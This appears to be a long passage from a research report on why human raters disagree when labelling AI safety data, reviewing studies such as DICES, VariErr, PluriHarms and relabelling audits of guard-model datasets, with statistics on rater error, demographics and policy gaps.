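Aroyo and colleagues found that agreement was higher within some groups than others, but the ranking depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most after correction for chance, while White raters most often gave the same answer as the rest of their group. *GRASP* (2023) divides agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders, so a value of 1 means that the two are equal. The ratio was 1.07 for men, 1.14 for Latine raters and 1.26 for White men. Even with a ratio of 1.26, agreement within the group would be only 0.30 if agreement with outsiders were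 0.24.

### What three raters miss

In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters chose "unsafe".

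With only three raters, the label for this conversation would depend heavily on who they were. At those rates, a majority of three White raters would choose "unsafe" about 30% of the time, and a majority of three Black raters about 78% of the time. Doubling the weight of the 35 "safe" votes would also flip the verdict.

The next table shows how little we can learn about a single example from a small panel, assuming that raters vote independently and have only two options.

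| Share of all raters who would choose "unsafe" | Chance that three raters all agree | Chance that most of three choose "safe" | Chance that most of 123 choose "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 35% | about 1% |
| 70% | 37% | 22% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 52% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

With three raters, an example that one rater in five would dispute looks unanimous about half the time. If 95% of raters would agree on an example, three raters split two to one 14% of the time, so a nearly clear case can look contested.

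Even large panels are only moderately precise. If 60% of 104 raters choose "unsafe", the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 51% to 69%. The interval is about twice as wide for a subgroup of 25, so the gap between Black and White raters on the lynching conversation could be partly due to chance. Among 350 conversations, chance alone could produce a few gaps of that size, so a claim about groups needs evidence from many conversations.

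In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) worked out how many ratings a benchmark needs to tell a better model from a worse one. They resampled DICES-350 ratings to simulate two models, then randomly altered 30% of the second model's responses. They needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, to detect the difference in accuracy. When they altered only 20%, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

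These figures account for a strict rater being strict on every conversation. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this, the p-value for 5,000 ratings fell from 0.045 to 0.019, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also suggests that using as many as 100 raters per item could make such comparisons more sensitive.

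The number of ratings needed per example varies by dataset, though. For a collection of social media comments, Pandita and colleagues needed only one rating per comment to compare accuracy. Training can also average over single votes on many similar prompts. A large panel is most useful when a developer wants to know why a particular example is hard.

### Separating the rater, the group and the conversation

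Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 ratings. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, a kind of regression that estimates effects for individuals and for groups at the same time. It gives each rating a hidden score, which is the sum of several parts:

score = group effects + rater's own effect + conversation's own effect + noise

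The rating is "safe" if the score is below one threshold, "unsafe" if it is above a second, and "unsure" in between. The group effects cover race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, and the model also adjusts for the phase of data collection. A rater who flags far more conversations than similar raters gets a high personal effect, and a conversation that raters of all kinds flag gets a high conversation effect.

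Estimates from the simplest version, which leaves out the groups, imply that an average rater has a 17% chance of calling an average conversation unsafe. The chance is 45% for a rater one standard deviation stricter than average and 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient. If the rater is average but the conversation is one standard deviation worse than average, the chance is 47%. The rater therefore matters almost as much as the conversation. About 32% of the variation in the hidden score comes from the conversation, 28% from the rater, and the remaining 40% from neither on its own.

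Adding demographics and the collection phase to the model raised the share of variation it explains only from 0.588 to 0.604. The comparison is rough because 44 raters did not report their race or ethnicity. Homan and colleagues also report that the added effects alone explain a share of 0.297, but much of that overlaps with what the personal and conversation effects already explained. So raters differ greatly in strictness, but their demographic group predicts it poorly.

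Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but some combinations did. South Asian women flagged more conversations than White raters, and East Asian women flagged fewer. Younger raters flagged more than older ones overall, but older raters flagged the lynching conversation more often.

The model estimates that Indigenous raters' chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20% on conversations that experts had rated benign to 53% on extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. But only ten raters were Indigenous. The model also estimates that having no education beyond high school had a large effect among them, with a multiplier of 3.12, where 1 would mean no effect. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

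The model has no term for country, although the raters lived in the United States and India. Its estimates for South Asian raters may therefore partly reflect where they lived or how they were recruited.

The unexplained 40% is the most important part for hard examples. It includes careless clicks, but also patterns such as a generally lenient rater being strict about racial violence, which the model can't capture because it only adds the rater's effect to the conversation's. Telling these apart would require the same people to label the same conversations again or explain their answers.

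### Graded scales and more countries

Newer datasets have finer rating scales, raters from more places or deliberately chosen borderline cases. The table compares them with DICES and includes the DICES raters who were later excluded.

| Dataset | What people rated | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Where raters lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Chatbot replies, 16 questions | 350 | 123 | 123 | United States |
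| DICES-990 | Chatbot replies, 24 questions | 990 | 173 | 60–70 | United States, India |
| D3CODE (2024) | Offensiveness of short texts | 4,554 | 4,309 | about 30 | 21 countries |
| DIVE (2025) | Harm in images and their prompts, five-point scale | 1,000 | 637 | about 32 | United States, United Kingdom |
| PluriHarms (2026) | Harm in prompts, scale of 0 to 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 | United States |

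Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built the DIVE dataset from prompts that people had written to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. They favoured items on which safety-trained raters had disagreed, then recruited at least 20 raters from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Overall agreement was 0.24, the same as in DICES.

The differences between broad groups were small. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups. When raters judged how harmful others would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters.

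In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful. They kept 150, mostly from the middle of the range, and asked 100 people to rate all of them by their own values. One prompt that divided raters was a question about which tools academic papers most often document in cases of self-harm.

Li and colleagues found that rater traits, including demographics and psychological measures, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when they included interactions between traits. Features of the prompt explained 27%. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

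Li and colleagues also tested WildGuard. On a scale from 0 to 1, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts were on average 0.40 away from the human ratings, compared with 0.39 for random numbers. Its underlying probabilities were somewhat closer, at 0.36. Verdicts of 0 or 1 are necessarily far from the ratings of borderline prompts, so these averages are little evidence of how WildGuard performs on clear cases.

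Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 candidate papers for *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters, including DICES-990, D3CODE and DIVE. Using multilevel models like those of Homan and colleagues, they found that demographics accounted for about 5% of the variance between raters on average, and cultural region for another 5% when tested separately. In DICES-990 the figures were 7.4% and 7.6%. Adding cultural region to demographics improved predictions in six of the eight datasets.

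Effects that are small on average can still change the labels of individual items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their answers to the World Values Survey, and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably find it unsafe. About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets they could test. In D3CODE, for example, all five raters from one group of countries found a post attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, while none of the eight raters from another group did.

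The 10% figure is probably too high, because the rule requires only that this pattern be more likely than not. Suppose raters in two groups of countries are both truly split 50–50 on an item. Chance differences in who rated it would still make the item count as culturally sensitive about 30% of the time. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the overall rate falls to about 3%.

But chance can't explain the whole pattern. In DICES-990, 107 conversations were rated unsafe only by the group containing the Indian raters, and 23 only by the group containing the American raters. If the differences were random, the two numbers should be much closer.

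### When groups differ, is the disagreement legitimate?

Li and colleagues argue that systematic disagreement is more than noise, and one of their experiments supports this well. They showed GPT-4.1 how a person had rated 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 others. The average error was 0.196, compared with 0.254 when they showed it the group's average ratings instead. If people were clicking carelessly, their past ratings would not help to predict their future ones. However, some of the gain may come from differences in how people use the scale, since two people with the same opinion of a prompt may rate it 60 and 80.

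Similarly, random slips that are equally common in every group would not produce consistent differences between groups. But carelessness can vary between groups, for example if one recruiting company checks its workers less thoroughly, and the result would look like a cultural difference in sensitivity. Under the DICES rule, a group that wrongly clicks "yes" on 1% of questions would flag 15% of harmless conversations, and a group that does so on 2% would flag 28%.

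Raters in a group can also misread the task in the same way. DICES raters judge whether a reply engages in or downplays a controversial topic. Suppose raters in one country think this covers any mention of a politician, and raters in the other think it covers only taking sides. Each group rates carefully and consistently, and the gap between them is stable, but one more sentence in the instructions would remove it. In this report's terms, those conversations are underspecified rather than contested.

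Or one group may know something that the other doesn't. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence explain Black raters' greater sensitivity to the lynching conversation. Some of the raters who chose "safe" may have understood the reference and judged that a bland reply did no harm, which would be a genuine disagreement. Others may have missed the reference and would change their answer if someone explained it. Vote counts can't distinguish these two cases, but if most of the "safe" votes came from raters who would change their answer, the conversation would be a difficult example with a clear label, and training harder on it would make sense.

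Weak group effects don't show that disagreement is mostly error, because two people of the same age, gender, ethnicity and country can hold opposing views about harm. Most of the variation between raters in these studies lies within demographic groups, and demographic data can't show how much of it reflects differences in values.

Even a sincere difference in values does not determine what a guard model should do. Saakyan and colleagues describe a post that congratulates Uganda on "fighting back" against homosexuality. In one group of countries, 11 of 15 raters judged it harmful, but in another only 1 of 5 did. Five raters are too few to establish what the second group thinks. If a larger sample confirmed the split, a company that forbids attacks on gay people could accept that the disagreement is real and still block the post.

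Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Researchers have since tried to do this by inferring the rule each DICES rater seems to follow.

### Older chatbots and today's guards

The DICES conversations come from a chatbot that Google described in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. About 22% of the DICES-350 conversations concern race and 14% politics, and most of the benign ones are banter. Guard models now also have to judge elaborate jailbreaks, long documents and instructions to AI agents. These more often require technical knowledge or careful reading, so difficulty may account for a larger share of their hard examples than it does in DICES.

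None of these datasets shows how common disagreement is in ordinary traffic, either. People wrote the DICES conversations to provoke a chatbot, and DIVE and PluriHarms deliberately selected borderline items. PluriHarms is the closest to guard data because it is recent and consists of prompts, but those prompts are synthetic and its raters all lived in the United States.

The raters also worked without the kind of detailed policy that a guard model enforces. Detailed guidelines substantially improved agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so the agreement of 0.24 may reflect the instructions as much as the raters. The trained experts who had earlier rated the DIVE images agreed more. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that on average 4.09 of the five gave the same rating. A developer would have to give a guard's own policy to a panel as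 large as the one for DICES to find out how much disagreement remains under that policy.

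## Studies that try to tell error from disagreement

Vote counts alone can't separate mistakes from differing views, so researchers need other evidence, such as the raters' reasons or the pattern in their other labels.

### Annotators who check their own labels

The most direct approach is to ask annotators whether they stand by what they wrote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* to build the VariErr dataset. Its task is natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The researchers drew 500 items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

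In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people read all the reasons for each item, including their own, with the names removed. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it approved their own reason for it.

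In one item, the premise says the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second sentence says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On the second look, they rejected their own reason, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators approved the reason, but the label still counts as an error because only the judgement of the annotator who chose it matters.

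In another item, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the question is whether Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose "entailment", and one of them also chose "neutral" because "his" could refer to another man. They all stood by their reasons, so both labels are valid.

Across the 500 items, the annotators gave 878 different labels and withdrew 129 of them, or 14.7%. Removing the withdrawn labels raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Some of the disagreement was therefore due to error, but much of it remained. Because these items were selected for being disputed, the 14.7% should not be taken as an estimate for safety data, or even for ordinary inference data.

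### Are the labels a model finds hard usually wrong?

Researchers can also use VariErr to check what a model's hard examples consist of. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained a small language model on all 878 labels and recorded the probability it gave each label after every pass through the data. A method called Datamaps then ranks the labels by their average probability, lowest first. Hard-example mining would select much the same labels as those at the top of this ranking.

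Of the 100 labels at the top of this ranking, about 24 were errors, compared with 15 in a random sample of 100. Another 18 to 30 were correct labels on items with only one valid label, the group that would contain the difficult examples. The rest, roughly half, were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. A developer who gave these 100 labels extra weight would therefore mostly reinforce errors or favour one valid label over another.

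The next table compares several methods for finding the errors. A method that ranked every error ahead of every valid label would have an average precision of 100.

| How the labels are ranked | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Low model probability during training (Datamaps) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's rating of each reason | 31.3 | 46 |
| Few votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
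| Few votes from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Little approval of the reasons from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Three people who had read the reasons found more errors than 100 crowd workers' votes revealed, so a few explanations are more useful than many votes for this purpose. GPT-4 also read the reasons, which gave it an advantage over Datamaps, and newer models would probably do better than GPT-4. The best result, 50.4, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and using Datamaps to break ties. Model failures therefore provide some information about errors, but they are more useful when combined with human votes.

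Even with the best human method, the people who assigned the top 100 labels stood by 53 of them, so a developer who deleted all 100 would remove more valid labels than errors.

Two rounds of annotation also take a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all annotators. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to save this labour by having language models write the reasons and then judge them. The models justified nearly every possible label, about three per item, compared with 1.76 for people. The best model reached an average precision of 26.8 at finding the errors, and the smaller ones were close to random.

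Zuo and colleagues also trained classifiers on VariErr with and without the withdrawn labels, then compared the classifiers' predictions with the votes of 100 crowd workers on other items. Removing the withdrawn labels increased the mismatch, measured by KL divergence, from 0.17 to 0.25. Some of these labels may have expressed views that many crowd workers share, or the crowd workers may have made the same mistakes. But part of the increase may have come from having fewer labels per item, which gives the classifier more confident targets whether or not the removed labels were wrong.

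### What a withdrawn label proves

If an annotator withdraws a label, that is good evidence it was a mistake, because annotators have no obvious reason to take back a sincere opinion. The evidence is weaker when other annotators gave persuasive reasons for a different label. On a question of values, those reasons may change the annotator's mind, even though the first label was sincere when it was given.

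The method also misses any mistake that an annotator makes twice. Someone who misreads an instruction in August will probably misread it the same way in November, and will approve the resulting label. Some labels, such as "neutral", are easy to defend because they commit the annotator to so little. Of 153 reasons for "neutral" that failed one or both kinds of check, 92 failed only because the other annotators rejected them. In safety labelling, an "unsafe" label chosen out of caution could be just as easy to defend.

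Chew and colleagues used VariErr to test their measurement framework for labelling error, with two definitions of error. One counts any label that differs from the consensus, and the other counts any label that its annotator later rejected.

The two definitions of error gave opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones, though this figure is partly circular because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. But the odds that annotators would reject their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous items (95% confidence interval: 8% to 50% lower). A developer who treats minority votes as errors would therefore find most of them on ambiguous items, where annotators are less likely to say their own label was wrong.

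The annotators also differed greatly in how often they withdrew their own labels. The estimates imply that an average annotator withdraws about 7% of labels, compared with 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above average and 2% for one a standard deviation below. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that the error rate in VariErr partly measures how self-critical the annotators were.

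Chew and colleagues propose another test of whether a task has one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator. It uses the second round, in which annotators approved or rejected each other's reasons. If the truth is shared, approval should vary mostly by item, because some items confuse everybody. If each annotator has a separate truth, far more of the variation should come from who gave the label and from pairs of annotators who consistently understand each other.

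In VariErr, the variance was 0.94 for items, 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs. By the paper's criterion, this looks more like a single truth. But Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit the task better, partly because the annotators differed so much as judges (a variance of 1.16). A judge who rejects many reasons may just be strict, though. Chew and colleagues also accept that a pair can agree consistently because both people use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they call the test evidence for individual truths, not proof.

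VariErr is not about safety, but its procedure could be used with a safety policy. For the earlier prompt about opening a grandfather's pill box, an annotator who had read only the first sentence might give the reason "a grandchild wants to help". This annotator would probably withdraw the label after seeing a colleague's reason that quotes "without him noticing". A rater who believes that carers sometimes have to move pills in secret would keep the label even after seeing that reason.

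If the policy doesn't mention carers, annotators who had to guess would also stand by their labels, so an underspecified prompt would look the same as a contested one. Developers could reduce this problem by asking annotators to cite the rule behind each label. If they disagree but nobody can cite a rule that fits, the policy probably has a gap.

### Inferring each rater's rules from the labels

Oesterling and colleagues try to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone, and they call the result an Annotator Policy Model. They avoid asking raters for reasons because doing so is expensive and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

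The first step is a shared list of concepts. GPT-4o listed the safety-related words and phrases in the BeaverTails texts. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related items, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", leaving 483 concepts. They then marked which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to describe the content without judging it, so the list can include "mentions a weapon" but not "promotes violence".

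The second step is to fit a simple model to one rater's labels. One version is a checklist in which concepts can only add weight towards "unsafe". The other is a set of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a drug and gives instructions", and a text that matches any rule is classified as unsafe. Both versions classify a text as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm. Because all raters share the same concepts, a researcher can compare two raters by listing the rules that only one of them seems to follow.

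Oesterling and colleagues checked the method in three ways, using language models as annotators.

They first measured how well the simple models predicted labels not used to train them. On BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across five language-model annotators. On WildGuardMix it ranged from 74% to 80%, but there the rule-based version caught only 48% to 62% of the answers an annotator had called unsafe. The paper's summary reports accuracy of over 80%, which holds for three of the five annotators on BeaverTails and almost none on WildGuardMix. So the inferred rules leave out a good part of how the annotators chose their labels.

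For the second check, the researchers created a known difference by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The method recovered both instructions. This was an easy test because the difference was one of topic and the concept list consists largely of topics. Real raters may differ over intent, tone or how much detail is dangerous, which would be harder to detect.

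For the third check, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove whatever the inferred rules had picked out, for instance by replacing a dangerous item with a harmless one. In most cases, the annotator's new verdict matched the one the rules predicted. Sometimes, though, GPT-4o only added a note saying the text was fiction.

In the same experiments, any two of the five language models used as annotators labelled 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails samples differently, even when both came from the same model family. Oesterling and colleagues expect human annotators to disagree more than this, but the BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed on about 18% of their safety labels, which is within the models' range. Neither BeaverTails nor WildGuardMix provides detailed guidelines, so some of these conflicts may come from missing instructions.

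### What the rules showed in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the human raters in DICES-350. They added concepts for what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They inferred a set of rules for each rater and another for the safety experts' labels, then looked for rules that a rater followed but the experts did not.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was fine. The instructions asked only about the reply, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task. If they are right, these labels are errors rather than signs of a stricter view of safety, and a developer could correct them with clearer instructions.

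Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or contradicting the user. Some raters marked the chatbot's follow-up questions as unsafe if they invited the user to say more about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle either point, so these conversations were underspecified.

This is useful evidence because a vote count would show only that some people had chosen "unsafe". But the paper doesn't report how many raters followed each pattern, so we can't work out from it what share of the disagreement in DICES was error. The analysis also appears to include all 123 raters, even the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for poor work.

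The main evidence here that a label is an error is that the rater's inferred rule conflicts with the instructions, but raters can have different reasons for following the same rule. One rater who marks every conversation with a racist user as unsafe may have misread the task. Another may have understood it but believe that any friendly reply to a racist does harm. Both could give the same labels, which would lead to the same inferred rule. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why.

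They also compared demographic groups by fitting rules to the majority label within each group. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds warmly, talks about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with a college education judged this unsafe, while those with no more than a high school education judged it safe.

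Oesterling and colleagues present such cases as differences in priorities, which would make the conversations contested, but the evidence for this is weak. A group's majority label can change when one or two people vote differently, and Homan and colleagues found that demographic groups predict DICES ratings poorly. The disagreement about tea could also come from differences in medical knowledge rather than values.

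The rule that picked out the tea conversation is also a strange description of a chatbot recommending tea. It requires false claims presented as true, manipulative or coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action, and a chatbot that refuses to comply. With only 350 conversations and many concepts to choose from, a rule can match the right conversation without describing what the raters objected to.

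The researchers suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those inferred from the majority, so that a guard would also flag what those groups consider harmful. Since the rules can only make a text less safe, each addition makes the guard stricter. A group that thinks the majority blocks too much could not make the guard more lenient, and any rule based on a misunderstanding would add to over-refusal.

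### Causes assigned by outside readers

Researchers can also read disputed cases themselves and decide what caused each dispute. Xu and colleagues did this for two preference datasets, in which annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. In a widely repeated result, they report that over 30% of the examples contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of these cases are pure annotation error.

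Both figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The first is well supported. Annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the examples in MultiPref, which has four annotators per example, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Together that is about 31%. Zhang and colleagues didn't count examples on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

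The second figure is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed examples in each dataset. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. An example could have several causes, such as when the answers differed in both length and format. They concluded that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements.

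The other 25% were not necessarily annotation errors. The list's "errors" category, which covers 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, refers to faults in the answers, such as invented facts. The list has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or misunderstood the task, so the study didn't measure how often annotators made mistakes. Its introduction nevertheless says that most disagreements come from personal preference rather than annotator error.

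Some disputes over faulty answers may be difficult examples, in which one answer contains a subtle mistake that only half of the annotators notice. It would be wrong to treat these cases as differences in taste or to delete them as noise.

The causes are also uncertain, because the researchers assigned them without asking the annotators. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so a researcher can nearly always cite length as the reason an annotator preferred one, even if the annotator made a mistake. When three of the researchers tested their categories on 50 further examples from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The reasons in VariErr are better evidence, because the annotators wrote them while labelling.

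Differences in taste belong in preference data, but not in the labels for a guard model that enforces a policy. Safety-related refusals played a part in 16% of the disputes in MultiPref and none of those in HelpSteer2. One of these MultiPref disputes was about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, more directly relevant to guards, tested whether a model's uncertainty shows which examples people disagree about. It used reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. If uncertainty tracked disagreement, a reward model's scores for the two answers being compared should be closer together on disputed examples. Ordinary reward models achieved only 0.40 to 0.49 at identifying strongly disputed examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion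 did somewhat better, reaching 0.65 at best. So developers can't assume that the examples a model is uncertain about are the ones people disagree about.

Studies of offensive language have also found that disagreement is often reasonable. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause. For *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen had native speakers of six languages label almost 3,000 Reddit comments, and found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible readings of the same comment. These tasks resemble safety labelling more than comparing answers does. But an annotator may still have chosen a defensible label by accident.

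### Separating gaps in the policy from clashes of values

None of these methods reliably separates underspecified examples from contested ones. In VariErr, annotators stand by their labels in both cases. An Annotator Policy Model shows only that some annotators follow a rule and others don't. Zhang and colleagues' category for underspecification covers ambiguous user prompts, not gaps in the annotators' instructions.

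*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much error comes from the task itself. After establishing the correct labels, researchers give the same instructions to two new annotators with relevant expertise and plenty of time. If these annotators also make systematic errors, the method attributes those errors to ambiguity in the task. In safety data, however, two careful people can both miss a well-disguised attack. The method would then classify a difficult example as ambiguous, and a developer might stop training on it.

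Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They also point out that some errors can be proved without knowing the right answer. Someone who can't name the tree in a photo can still tell that it isn't a strawberry. Similarly, a reviewer can reject a label that describes a plain refusal as bomb-making instructions without settling what the policy says about borderline cases.

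A more direct test would be to change the policy and ask the same raters again. For the DICES conversations in which the chatbot changed the subject, a developer could add a rule that this counts as a safe reply. Raters who had been guessing should switch their labels without objecting. Those who think changing the subject does harm might also switch to follow the rule, so the developer would have to ask them separately whether they agree with it. If they don't, the dispute remains even though the policy now determines the label.

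The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes close to this, but it compared different groups of annotators and had no before-and-after labels from the same people. Oesterling and colleagues list the effect of policy changes on agreement as future work.

On some topics, even the people best placed to write a clearer rule disagree about what it should be. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether a chatbot's responses were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes this to their different clinical frameworks and norms, so a company would have to choose one framework for its guard.

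## Audits that relabel the examples guard models get wrong

Few developers can pay for a hundred votes per example or for two rounds of written reasons. When they doubt a dataset's labels, they more often recheck the examples that their guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. Several teams published such audits in 2025 and 2026, with very different results. One team changed more than a quarter of the labels. Another judged that half of its guard's apparent failures were labelling errors. In a blind check of ordinary benchmark items, the judges disagreed with only about 6% of the labels. Much of the difference comes from how each team chose the examples and the judges.

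### Prompts that a model is unsure about

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled hard prompts from WildGuardMix to build a dataset called AIMS. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts and ran them on the rest. They kept prompts whose average score was between 0.35 and 0.65, where 0.5 means the classifiers could not tell safe from harmful. About 70% of these prompts were adversarial, meaning someone wrote them to disguise a request or trick a model.

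Six university students who had taken courses in language processing labelled the prompts. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to get, then chose between "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". They could see WildGuard's definitions of harm but not the original label or each other's answers. They took a median of 57 seconds per prompt.

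The students could also mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or if they didn't want to label it. Mostly for these reasons, the team dropped 222 of the 1,946 annotations (11.4%), leaving 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

When Ferrao and colleagues merged the four options into "safe" and "harmful", the students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% moving from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Moves from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). Ferrao and colleagues suggest that automated labellers miss disguised harm more often than people do. This is plausible because language models did much of the work on WildGuardMix. If it is right, some of these prompts are difficult examples that the dataset mislabelled.

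### How many of the changed labels were wrong?

The new labels are not necessarily better than the old ones. Two or more students labelled 225 of the prompts, with a kappa of 0.55. If about half of the prompts are harmful, two raters would agree on 50% by chance, so this kappa means that the students agreed on about 77.5% (0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5) and disagreed on about 22.5%. The new labels differed from WildGuardMix's on 27.5%, only five percentage points more.

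Ferrao and colleagues observe that students who disagreed mostly chose neighbouring points on the four-point scale, and they take this as support for merging the scale into two labels. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also neighbouring points, and a disagreement over which one applies changes the final label.

The 22.5% must include some plain mistakes, because the students spent only about a minute on each prompt. Suppose every prompt has one correct label and all mistakes are independent. Two students who each mislabel 13% of prompts would then disagree on about 22.5%. About 20% of the original labels would have to be wrong for the students to differ from WildGuardMix on 27.5%. Under these assumptions, relabelling cut the error rate by about a third, from 20% to 13%.

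The other extreme is that the students made no slips and every disagreement between them was a real difference of opinion. Most of the "corrections" would then have replaced one defensible label with another. The published figures are consistent with both extremes, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

The students' sentences about intent could help explain why their labels differ. If two students describe the same goal but choose different labels, they disagree about what counts as harmful. If they describe different goals, one may have missed something. Ferrao and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.62 between pairs of sentences, where 1 means identical meaning, but they don't relate this to whether the labels matched.

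They tested whether the new labels are more useful for training. A large language model wrote a justification for each label, and a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, learned to produce both the justification and the label. The smaller model's average F1 on five benchmarks was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels on the same prompts, and 0.822 with both the students' labels and their sentences about intent.

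A gain of 0.011 is small enough to be partly luck. For another model in the same study, with an average F1 of 0.818, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.807 to 0.830. Gemma-3-12B already had an F1 of 0.802 before any of this training, so training it on about a thousand hard prompts with their original labels did not help. This is one experiment with one model, but we would expect this result if a fifth of the labels were wrong or if many of them reflected one side of a dispute.

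### Failures judged by the developer's own policy

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes how the guard's developers reviewed 1,420 prompts on which its answer contradicted a benchmark's label. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be mislabelled, 648 (45.6%) to be errors by the guard, and 41 (2.9%) to be controversial.

HaloGuard's developers don't disclose whether people or a language model made these judgements, how many judges saw each prompt, or whether the judges knew the guard's answer. They say the standard was HaloGuard's "constitution", their own written policy, which they had also used to generate the guard's training data, including pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts.

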